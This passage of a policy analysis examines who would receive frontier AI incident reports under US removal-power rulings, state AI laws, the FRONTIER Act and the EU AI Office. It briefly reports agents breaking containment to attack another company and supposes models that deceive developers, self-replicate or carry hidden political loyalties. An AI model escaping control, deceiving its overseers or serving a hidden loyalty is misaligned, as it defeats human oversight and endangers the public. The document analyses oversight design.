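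Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, disputes the majority's history. She notes that Congress has created commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, with the agreement of presidents from both parties. She also argues that Parliament could limit any removal power the English Crown had, and that the First Congress settled whether the president could remove officials at all without considering whether Congress could set conditions. The majority replies that these are the same question, since Congress cannot limit a power that the Constitution gives to the president.

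For AI reports, the most useful part of Sotomayor's dissent is its discussion of the other safeguards in a commission's design. A president can get around a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, cut a seven-year term short, or reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had two members left on the day of the ruling. A president is likely to dismiss the minority-party commissioners first, and they have the most reason to dissent.

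### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, five justices reached a different result for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), allowing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, to stay in office while her lawsuit over her dismissal continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

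Trump had not followed the required procedure, which entitles a governor to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline for responding. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet this standard. Roberts also set a fairly high bar for "cause", which must show that a governor is unfit for the post and cannot be a pretext for finding a more agreeable replacement. If any alleged misstep were enough, he reasoned, governors' awareness of this would affect what they said and how they voted. The majority thus accepted that the threat of dismissal can change an official's behaviour.

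The majority treated the central bank differently for historical reasons. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and kept it free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton had warned that the mere suspicion of political direction would ruin the bank's credit. The majority placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition as the First Bank and the Second Bank, which followed in 1816.

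Hamilton's reasoning would apply well to an AI body, because suspicion would devalue its findings too. Sotomayor asked why such a principle should apply only to monetary policy. But the majority relied on the central bank's historical predecessors as well as its function, and the Congressional Research Service infers that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies. It is hard to think of one for AI testing. The dissenters also offered three early federal boards as models of partial independence, but the *Slaughter* majority rejected all three because it found that the president could remove their members.

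Congress could not easily avoid the problem by sending AI reports to the Federal Reserve. According to a footnote in *Cook*, the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Reports on AI failures in the payment system might be close enough to monetary policy, but reports of stolen model weights almost certainly would not be.

The votes also suggest that the Court is unlikely to extend the exception to an AI regulator. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. If the three *Slaughter* dissenters favoured an exception for AI and the other four justices opposed it, both Roberts and Kavanaugh would have to side with the dissenters to form a majority. Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Cook* stressed the danger of economic turmoil and the government's acceptance of the central bank's status, and a new AI commission could not rely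 on either point.

### An AI commission that can compel and fine

Neither decision concerned an AI commission, so what follows is inference. If Congress created a five-member commission that could require incident reports from developers, demand their logs, and fine those that refused, *Slaughter* would almost certainly let the president dismiss its members at will.

The powers that the Supreme Court called "executive through and through" include the FTC's authority to decide what documents and information a company must supply before it acquires another. An AI regulator would exercise much the same power if it set the contents of AI incident reports. If it could also investigate and fine, the case for treating its powers as executive would be even stronger.

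A court that struck down the for-cause rule would probably leave the rest of the law in place. The majority noted that the Court usually removes only the invalid clause, although according to Paul, Weiss, the justices did not decide this point for the FTC. Legislators who voted for an independent AI commission could therefore end up with one that has all its intended powers but answers to the president. They could try to prevent this with a fallback clause that sends reports to a congressional committee if a court strikes down the for-cause rule.

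These limits apply only to federal bodies, because *Slaughter* interprets Article II, which created the presidency. State constitutions and state courts determine whether California or New York may protect a state official from dismissal by a governor.

### A body that only studies and publishes

A body with fewer powers has a better chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to help Congress with its own functions. It also cited a distinction from *Buckley* between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part of the opinion that contains the first statement but not the part that contains the second, which therefore had five votes.

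An AI body of this kind would receive developers' reports, analyse them, and publish its conclusions or send them to Congress. It would not write rules or impose penalties. In 1935 the Court described the FTC's studies for Congress in similar terms, and this is the only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that the new majority left in place.

This is open to doubt, however, because the *Slaughter* opinion also calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". The two passages can probably be reconciled by distinguishing investigations into whether a company has broken the law from those that gather facts for legislators, but an inquiry into an AI incident may well do both.

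Sotomayor named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the commissions likely to come under full presidential control. Her list is not binding, and a dissenter has some incentive to describe a ruling as broadly as possible. Still, the board's job is very similar to that of an AI incident investigator. The 2025 order on Harris's board also suggests that such an investigator could come under presidential control. The justices thought that Harris's board probably held considerable executive power, even though it mostly decides cases about the government's own employees.

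A body that only advises Congress could probably keep for-cause protection. It would be less likely to keep it if it could issue its own subpoenas, because an order that binds a private company looks a lot like executing a mandate against that company. Congress could instead reserve subpoenas for its own committees and let the body ask those committees for help.

Someone must also enforce developers' duty to report. Congress could write the duty into a statute and leave enforcement to the Justice Department, so that the body receiving the reports never acts against a company. But the *Slaughter* majority treated the decision to sue as a core presidential power, so a president who preferred not to hear about AI incidents could decline to enforce the duty. The body might then receive very few reports, even though its members were protected from dismissal. Under the 2026 rulings, each power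 that would help the body obtain information also weakens its claim to independence.

### A recipient inside the legislative branch

Congress could instead place the recipient of AI reports in its own branch. The main limit is *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which held that Congress may not give executive work to an official it can remove. The case concerned the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office and had been given the job of determining budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. By inference, a congressional AI office could receive, study and publish reports, but could not fine a developer or order it to change its practices.

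A pending case about the US Copyright Office shows that an office's place in government may not settle who controls it. The office is part of the Library of Congress. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, advises Congress and runs the copyright registration system. Trump dismissed the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. SCOTUSblog reported that Perlmutter's office released a report on AI the next day, with recommendations that Trump allegedly disagreed with, and that she received an email dismissing her the day after that. The timing suggests that the report may have prompted her dismissal, but Hayden was dismissed before the report came out, so the White House may have already planned to replace the library's leadership.

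The two sides disagree about whether the Library of Congress belongs to the executive or the legislative branch (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*). The government argues that Perlmutter "wields executive power" when she regulates copyright (Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Won't Immediately Let Trump Fire Copyright Office Head*). Her lawyers make the narrower argument that only the librarian can remove her, and that Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official whom Trump named as acting librarian, did not lawfully hold that post (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction Preserving Register of Copyrights*).

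A district judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter, but the D.C. Circuit ordered the government to let her work while the case continued, citing a "genuinely extraordinary situation", according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left that order in place. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) noted that the Court's two-sentence decision did not resolve whether a president can remove officials at the Library of Congress. The district judge asked both sides for further arguments on 2 July, according to Reid's *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026).

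An AI office that only informed Congress would be in a stronger position than Perlmutter's, because it would not register or regulate anything. If Congress also chose its head, the president would have little basis for claiming the power to dismiss that person. This looks like the federal option most secure against the president.

It offers much less protection against Congress. The majority party controls the office's budget and could close the office. If the president belongs to that party, its leaders may want to suppress the same report he does. Even so, members of the minority party would be nearby, and the law could guarantee them access to everything the office receives.

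### Deputies and career staff

Most of the people who handle AI reports, such as the engineers who run tests and the analysts who read what companies send, are inferior officers or ordinary civil servants rather than commissioners. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may protect them from dismissal.

Older cases allow Congress to protect inferior officers from dismissal. In 1886 the Court upheld protection for an inferior officer whom a department head had appointed, and *Morrison* reached a similar result a century later. But the *Slaughter* majority approvingly quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from "the lowest officers" to the president. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the same logic extends to inferior officers and perhaps to career staff. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the decision makes such arguments possible. The Philadelphia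 Inquirer (2026) reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, said the decision could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

If *Morrison* remains good law, Congress could create an officer inside an ordinary agency who is protected from dismissal and has one narrow duty, such as releasing a summary of each incident report. Before *Slaughter*, the Court described the *Morrison* exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, and this job might qualify. The 2010 ban on two layers of protection from dismissal should not apply, because the president could still dismiss the head of the agency at will. The idea is untested, and it depends on a precedent that the Court has neither overruled nor endorsed.

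Civil service law gives most career staff considerable protection against dismissal, with an exception for confidential and policy-related posts. The president can widen that exception, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that extended it to tens of thousands more positions in both independent and executive agencies. The exception could plausibly cover an analyst who recommends how to respond to a dangerous model, while an engineer who only measures what the model can do has a better argument for keeping the protection.

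Job protections for agency staff matter even when the president controls the head of the agency. Protected staff can keep accurate files, refuse to alter a test result, and tell a later inquiry what happened. If staff also serve at will, the president can threaten to fire everyone at the agency who has read the report.

### What Congress can still do

Congress still has several ways to limit a president's influence over an agency, and the Congressional Research Service lists the main ones. Their usual drawback is that the agency acts more slowly or cannot act at all. That may be acceptable when the fear is an overactive regulator, but with AI reports the fear is often that officials will do nothing, and some of these tools could make that more likely.

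A quorum rule bars a commission from acting when too few members are in office. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, already has one. The Senate can use such a rule against a president by refusing to confirm nominees. But if a five-member AI commission needed three members to publish a finding, a president could block publication by dismissing three members and nominating no replacements.

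Supermajority voting has a similar weakness. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would stop the president's party from acting alone against a company, but it would also let any two members block publication. For disclosure, it would probably be better to let any two members release a finding, though that would help only while the minority members kept their seats.

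Senate confirmation gives senators influence over who is appointed, and Congress could extend it to inferior officers, including the head of a testing centre. Senators can ask a nominee to promise to publish unwelcome results, but they cannot keep that person in office afterwards, and a president may try to install an acting head without Senate confirmation.

Congress can also take back powers it has delegated, divide them among agencies, or abolish a commission. Gorsuch doubted that it would do so often. A president can veto a bill that reduces presidential power, so undoing a law that needed only a simple majority to pass may take two-thirds of both houses.

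Procedural duties suit AI reports best. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work, according to the Congressional Research Service, and laws already govern how agencies write regulations, decide cases and collect information. By extension, Congress could require an agency that receives AI incident reports to log them and send each one to the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee within a fixed number of days. These duties would bind the agency even if the president could dismiss its head at will. A president might object that they interfere with control over national security information, and neither *Slaughter* nor *Cook* resolves that dispute.

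## US laws and bills: who would receive frontier AI reports

As of December 2026, no federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws. The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The table compares the bill and the draft with the California and New York laws and with the federal reporting rule that President Joe Biden created in 2023.

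| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Draft of June 2026 | In committee |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Director of CAISI | Under secretary for AI security, Commerce Department |
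| Who appoints the head | President, with Senate consent | Governor, with state senate consent | Governor, with state senate consent (head of the department) | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Main reports | Training plans, security, holders of weights, test results | Incidents; risks from internal use | Incidents | Incidents; risks from internal use; audits | Incidents; risks from internal use; audits |
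| Deadline for incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who else learns of incidents | Nobody by right | Legislature and governor, in an anonymised yearly summary; others if the office chooses | Readers of the office's yearly report | State attorneys general who opt in; Congress, in an anonymised yearly summary | State attorneys general who opt in; Congress, in an anonymised yearly summary |
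| What developers publish | Nothing | Safety framework; model reports | Safety framework | Safety framework; model reports | Safety framework; model reports; redacted audits |
| Who can sue | Federal government | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |

Every recipient in the table works in an executive department rather than an independent commission. Of these recipients, state attorneys general, who mostly appear in the last two rows, have the most freedom to contradict a president or governor.

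### The federal rule that a new president revoked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial readiness, to impose duties on companies training the largest models (Fortune, 2026). A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect this information every quarter, but it never issued a final rule.

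Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without a vote in Congress and without dismissing anybody. The order had given nobody outside the executive branch a right to the reports, so no legislator or state official could object to losing them.

By May 2026 the Trump administration had come to favour oversight it once criticised. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told reporters that companies should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune. This change is an example of the credibility problem that leads governments to delegate, though supporters of reporting may welcome it. A developer or a legislator could not have relied on either president's policy lasting.

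### State recipients

California's SB 53 is a statute, so a new governor cannot revoke it alone. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The governor can dismiss the office's director at will, and the director decides whether legislators see a report before the yearly summary.

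The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they take their concerns to the state attorney general. This second reporting route may be more useful when the governor is reluctant to act, because the attorney general can learn of a problem even if the emergency office stays silent. The attorney general is also the only official who can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

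New York changed who would receive reports before the RAISE Act became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the elected attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments with legislators, and the amended law makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services the main recipient. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to handling confidential information from powerful companies and asking for more. It probably has better supervisory habits than an emergency office. But the governor chooses its superintendent, and the attorney general, who can still sue, has a smaller role in receiving reports than the legislature first intended.

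Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when it enacted SB 315. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors intend their bill to displace all three state laws.

### Attorneys general and governors' appointees

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. The governor appoints the attorney general in five states, the legislature does in Maine, and the state supreme court does in Tennessee.

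An elected attorney general has a separate mandate and staff, and a governor generally cannot dismiss one. If the official in the earlier example, who weighs disclosure against losing the job, were an elected attorney general, the risk of dismissal would be close to zero until the next election. The attorney general may even gain from disclosure, because voters can reward it and many attorneys general later run for governor.

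Elected attorneys general can still have reasons to stay quiet. They usually defend state agencies in court, so a report about the state's own misuse of AI could embarrass a client. In 2026 the governor and the attorney general belonged to the same party in all three states with frontier AI laws, and an attorney general who needs that party's support may not want to fight its governor in public. These concerns would mostly not apply to a report that embarrassed a president from the other party.

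This makes state attorneys general a rough substitute for the minority-party members of a federal commission. Under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can now dismiss those commissioners at will, but the ruling gives the president no power over officials elected by a state's voters. A federal bill that sends copies to state attorneys general therefore restores some of the independence that the ruling took away. How much it restores depends on whether the attorneys general receive the copies and what they may do with them.

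### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a stand-alone version of the frontier AI part of the earlier draft.

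The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It reports incidents and publishes a report on each new model.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It adds a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, a registration, and a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
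- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work continuously and report at least every six months.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but asked for improvements.

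### The path of an incident report

The FRONTIER Act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. They resemble those in California's law, except that tampering with weights or losing control of a model counts even if it causes no harm. California counts these two only if they lead to death or injury.

California judged OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face to be below its threshold, but the incident looks like a loss of control, because agents broke out of containment and attacked another company. The bill does not define "loss of control", however, so a company's lawyers could dispute that reading. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), the incident also prompted one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, to seek new language on containing models.

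A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The report could be very short. It would have to give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether the event involved internal use of the model, although the under secretary could require more by regulation. Members of the public could also file reports confidentially, which would let an employee alert the government, but the bill contains no protection against retaliation.

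The under secretary must review each developer's report but has no duty to investigate it, answer it, publish it or warn the secretary. Congress and the president would get only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting by 1 January 2028, excluding anything that might compromise national security. The under secretary could probably suppress a single embarrassing report without breaking this part of the law.

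### Copies for state attorneys general

The main protection against this is the right of state attorneys general to "opt in" to receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose, as in the theory section, that the federal recipient would publish 20% of serious incidents, and that outsiders who see none published estimate a 16.7% chance that one occurred that year. Now suppose that ten attorneys general also receive copies, and each has a 10% chance of revealing an incident that the federal recipient hides.

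If the ten act independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 65%, even if none of them is particularly brave. The public then learns of 72% of serious incidents, and hearing nothing lowers its estimate to about 6.5%. In practice, the same confidentiality rules and security fears would affect all ten, so their decisions would not be independent and the real gain would be smaller.

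Sending a report to more offices also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten offices had an independent 2% chance of losing a report to hackers, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. A developer that expects leaks may write a vaguer report. Sending reports to ten offices rather than two therefore gives more protection from suppression but may make companies less candid.

The bill's wording leaves a federal official in control of the copies that state attorneys general would receive. Attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" regulations by the under secretary, but another section provides only that the under secretary "may" write those regulations. If the under secretary never wrote them, the states could end up arguing in court about whether they had a right to the copies yet. Apparently the federal office would pass on incident reports, but the bill sets no deadline for doing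 so.

Unlike incident reports, yearly audits under the bill go directly from the developer, in redacted form, to the under secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, so no federal official can hold them back. Applying the same rule to incident reports would require only a small change to the text and would greatly increase independence from political leadership. Legislators could also let attorneys general confirm that a report exists without revealing its contents, since the bill has no clear rule about what they may disclose.

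State attorneys general could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But once the US attorney general sues a company, no state may bring a new case over the same violation, and any existing state case stops. It can resume if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it, settle for a small penalty in a binding judgment, and probably block the states' cases. The rule also has a legitimate purpose, because a company should not face fifty cases about one missed deadline. To guard against abuse, a judge could hear from the states and then review whether any settlement is fair.

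### The under secretary for AI security

A new under secretary would handle almost everything in the bill. This official would write the rules for safety frameworks, license the verification organisations, run the reporting channels, and receive unredacted versions of some documents that the public would see only in part. One line in the definitions creates the position by providing that the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary.

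The under secretary's post has no fixed term, no list of qualifications and no limit on the grounds for dismissal. In American law, whoever appoints an official can normally remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. The secretary could therefore dismiss the under secretary at will, and the president could dismiss a secretary who refused to do so.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The article suggests that the sponsors may have changed the title without reconsidering the method of appointment, since the earlier draft gave most of these duties to the head of CAISI, who was already the secretary's appointee. Senate confirmation would let senators question the nominee in public, but it would not protect the person afterwards.

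The article's criticism about resources may matter more. The draft authorised $100 million a year and let the government pay technical experts above the usual scale. The bill authorises no money for the new office, gives it no special hiring powers, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering companies. Most of its rules are due within 180 days. An under secretary who depends on the secretary for staff, computers and money would have reasons to cooperate even without a threat of dismissal.

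The office would also have little power to investigate. The under secretary could not issue subpoenas, and the bill contains no general power to demand logs or question employees after an incident. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board have such powers.

The bill does partly address this for very large developers. After an incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment by a verification organisation, which would have access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. The under secretary could then ask for the supporting material. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would face no equivalent inquiry, although its model could still be dangerous.

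Under the 2026 Supreme Court rulings, investigative powers weaken a body's claim to protection from dismissal. But the under secretary would have no such protection anyway, so adding subpoena power would not reduce the office's independence. Under the current text, the president would control the office, and without subpoena power it would be poorly equipped to investigate on the public's behalf.

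Congress could also protect a separate records officer from at-will removal. This officer would log each incident report and send copies to the states and Congress, and might qualify for the *Morrison* exception. An under secretary who writes rules and grants licences would be too powerful to qualify.

### Verifiers chosen by companies and licensed by the government

The verification organisations are the bill's best source of findings that neither a company nor the government wrote. They send each assessment to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the under secretary sees it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. This duty would still apply if the under secretary neglected the job, was loyal to political leaders, or was absent.

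"Independent" in this part of the bill means independent of the AI industry. An applicant has to demonstrate this independence, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would report on it every year. No similar test covers independence from political leadership. The under secretary decides who gets a licence, and must revoke it after finding, for example, that technology has made an organisation's methods obsolete. An honest official would need this ground for revocation because AI testing methods go out of date, but it is broad enough that an official could also use it to threaten an organisation over an unwelcome assessment.

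Redactions are another point of control. Developers may remove material from an assessment for reasons that include national security. If an official thinks they have removed too much, the under secretary decides whether the redaction was justified. This works well when a company is hiding its own failure, but if the passage concerns a government customer, both the company and the under secretary may prefer to leave it out. In those cases, a review by a judge, or by a congressional committee cleared to read the full text, would be more convincing.

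### The power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

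The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. The secretary could take no action on a model that the expert who receives the reports judges dangerous, or stop one that the expert judges safe, and the disagreement would not automatically become public.

The bill has some substantial safeguards. The secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of any order, the reasons for it, and any technical assessment within three days. Final orders require written findings and publication, and developers can challenge them in court. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on these grounds by another route, so a president who wanted to act would have to go through the secretary and leave a record that Congress could read.

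The provisional order is the weak point. The secretary could issue one without a technical assessment, and without warning the company if the danger seemed too urgent. Before a final order, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. There is a good reason for this, since a 45-day delay for litigation would be absurd if a model were copying itself across the internet. But the same power would let an administration halt a disfavoured company's new model for several weeks around an election or a share sale.

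An order can also apply to only some users, so the secretary could block a dangerous use without closing a whole service. But the secretary could instead stop the public from using a powerful model while federal agencies continued to use it. Forethought's coup scenarios depend on that sort of exclusive access. Congress would at least know about it, which the current voluntary arrangements don't guarantee.

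Inaction by the secretary would leave less evidence, because the secretary has no duty to respond to reports. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the bill entitles participating state attorneys general to receive the organisation's referrals. Nobody is required to report incidents at companies outside the top tier to the secretary.

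### What was lost from the earlier draft

The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft that its sponsors circulated for comment but did not formally introduce. It would have written CAISI into law and made its director the recipient of the reports. The secretary would have appointed the director, so the chain of political control would have been the same as under the FRONTIER Act.

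In other respects, the draft offered outsiders more. The director would have sent two congressional committees a yearly assessment of new security-relevant abilities in AI models, including those experts expected in later years. A legislature worried about how a president might use an advanced hacking model needs this kind of information. The director would also have reported gaps in the government's authority. The FRONTIER Act's yearly report covers only incidents. The draft also had a section on whistleblower protection, which the sponsors dropped.

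Its weaknesses were different. It gave companies 15 days to report an incident and barred CAISI from publishing information that a company had voluntarily shared unless the company agreed. It gave the director a right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, which would have helped warnings reach the president but not anyone who might need to check the president. The centre's legal basis would have expired after three years unless Congress voted to keep it, at a time when some members might be angry about its latest findings.

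The draft would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about dangerous AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's limits on the states are narrower but have no end date.

A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would also have established CAISI in law. It required the secretary, "acting through the Under Secretary", to appoint the centre's director and ensure that the person had suitable experience. This requirement would make it harder to appoint someone loyal but unqualified, but it would not protect a qualified director who published something unwelcome.

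None of these proposals was close to becoming law at the end of 2026. Kelley reported that Subramanyam wanted a committee to consider the FRONTIER Act in September, but LegiScan lists only its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In December, AI bills were still in committee as members of Congress discussed plans for the next session, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and could then correct the opt-in rule and the under secretary's position.

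### If the states lose their reports

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill would displace existing state laws, though its sponsors intend it to.

If the bar does cover those laws, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator would lose their incident reports, while attorneys general across the country could get copies of the federal incident reports. This might improve independence, because most of the new recipients would be elected officials rather than governors' appointees. States such as Texas, which has no right to California's reports, would also gain a source of information.

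The timing is a worse problem, because the bar has no delayed start date but the under secretary would have 180 days to open the federal reporting channel. During that period, there might be no one anywhere with a legal right to receive an incident report. If the secretary left the post empty or unfunded, the gap could last much longer, and the bill would not give the states their powers back. Congress could avoid this by keeping state reporting duties in force until the federal channel opened and the first attorneys general began to receive copies.

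### Proposals for a commission

Congress has considered bodies more like traditional commissions. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act, introduced in 2022 and revised in 2023, would have created a five-member regulator for large online platforms. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission for technology companies in 2023. Neither bill passed. Their sponsors could assume that fixed terms would give commissioners some protection from dismissal, but after *Slaughter* a president could almost certainly dismiss the members of either body at will.

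Dozens of AI bills had reached Congress by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most prominent recent call for a commission, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), calls on Congress to set up a temporary, bipartisan body with members from government and the private sector to work out what the government's role should be. Baird cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

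The 9/11 Commission is an encouraging precedent for publishing findings against a sitting government. Leaders of both parties in Congress chose nine of its ten members, it had subpoena power, and its report described failures under two presidents. But it investigated one event and then closed. A similar AI commission could study how agencies use frontier models or why a particular incident happened, but it could not keep receiving reports within 72 hours for years unless Congress made it permanent.

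Private-sector members would bring knowledge that the government lacks, but also a conflict of interest. A member from an AI company, even if willing to criticise the president, might be much less willing to criticise that company's safety tests. Congress could have such people advise the commission without voting on its findings.

### What reports would reveal about government misuse

Even if Congress gave every report to a fully independent person who could not be threatened or bribed, that person would learn little about how the government itself uses AI, because the reports mostly cover other things.

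The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as the earlier draft did and as SB 53 does. Harm from a catastrophic risk would therefore not be reportable if it came from lawful federal activity. Stolen weights and loss of control would still be reportable, because their definitions do not mention catastrophic risk. If an agency lost control of a military model, the developer would have to report the event once it learned enough about it. But many government contracts stop developers from seeing how agencies use their models, so the developer might never learn enough.

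Unlawful federal activity is not excluded from reporting, but the developer would have to make the first judgment about what is unlawful within 72 hours, possibly about its largest customer and with little access to the facts. The Justice Department could issue an opinion that the activity was legal, and the under secretary works for the same administration. If a court later disagreed, the report would already be months or years late.

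The definition of catastrophic risk excludes much more because it requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. A government could use AI to monitor its opponents, select them for prosecution or manipulate an election without causing harm on that scale. Removing the words about lawful federal activity would still leave these uses unreported.

A model with a hidden loyalty to one politician could also go unreported. The bill covers a model that deceives its own developer, but a company that deliberately built in the loyalty would not be deceived. A verification organisation with full access might discover the loyalty if it considered such loyalty a possible cause of catastrophic risk and tested for it.

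One advantage of Executive Order 14110 was that it required companies to report who possessed a model's weights. An independent reader of those reports might have noticed that a particular agency had obtained its own copy, and the test results would have indicated what the agency could do with it. But the reports went to the Commerce Department, which had no duty to tell Congress.

Under the FRONTIER Act, some of the most relevant reports would go to the under secretary, the official least able to use them against the government. A developer would normally publish a report, including the results of its risk assessments, when it releases a model. If it supplies the model under a confidentiality obligation for security reasons, it could send the report to the under secretary and delay publication until it releases the model without such an obligation. If only an intelligence agency uses the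 model, that release may never happen, and the report may never be published. The states' right to copies does not cover these reports.

There are sound reasons not to publish the abilities of a secret military model, but they do not require that an at-will appointee be the only reader of the report outside the agencies that use the model. Congress could require the developer to send the same report to the leaders of both parties on the intelligence committees, which already handle such secrets. It could also require the developer to report certain kinds of access regardless of how the agency used the model, such as access to a version with its safeguards removed or an agreement that gives one office exclusive use. The developer would know these facts without monitoring the agency.

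Reporting rules could more easily cover state governments, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how their own agencies buy and use AI. A state legislature could require each agency to tell an elected auditor which models it uses for policing or benefits. A governor who disliked the findings could not dismiss the auditor.

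## European and British law: the AI Office, national authorities and the AI Security Institute

The EU's AI Office can demand a company's documents, gain access to its models and prepare fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No American body that receives frontier AI reports has comparable powers. But the AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act's definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, describes the office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. A developer that reports an incident to the AI Office therefore reports to an institution led by politicians.

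### From the director to the commissioners

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* placed the office inside DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. The office follows the department's yearly management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Its director answers to the department's director-general, who answers to the commissioner for technology. That commissioner is one of 27 in the College, which takes the Commission's decisions by majority vote and appoints its directors and directors-general.

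Dismissal is a weaker threat in Brussels than in Washington. Under the EU's staff rules, the Commission can dismiss permanent officials only for misconduct or persistent poor performance. But it can transfer officials to other posts or retire directors early if it judges that this serves the institution, and temporary staff depend on contract renewal. An official who thinks an order is improper can ask for it in writing, and must then obey unless it is plainly illegal or breaches safety standards. This probably deters some interference, because the superior has to leave evidence.

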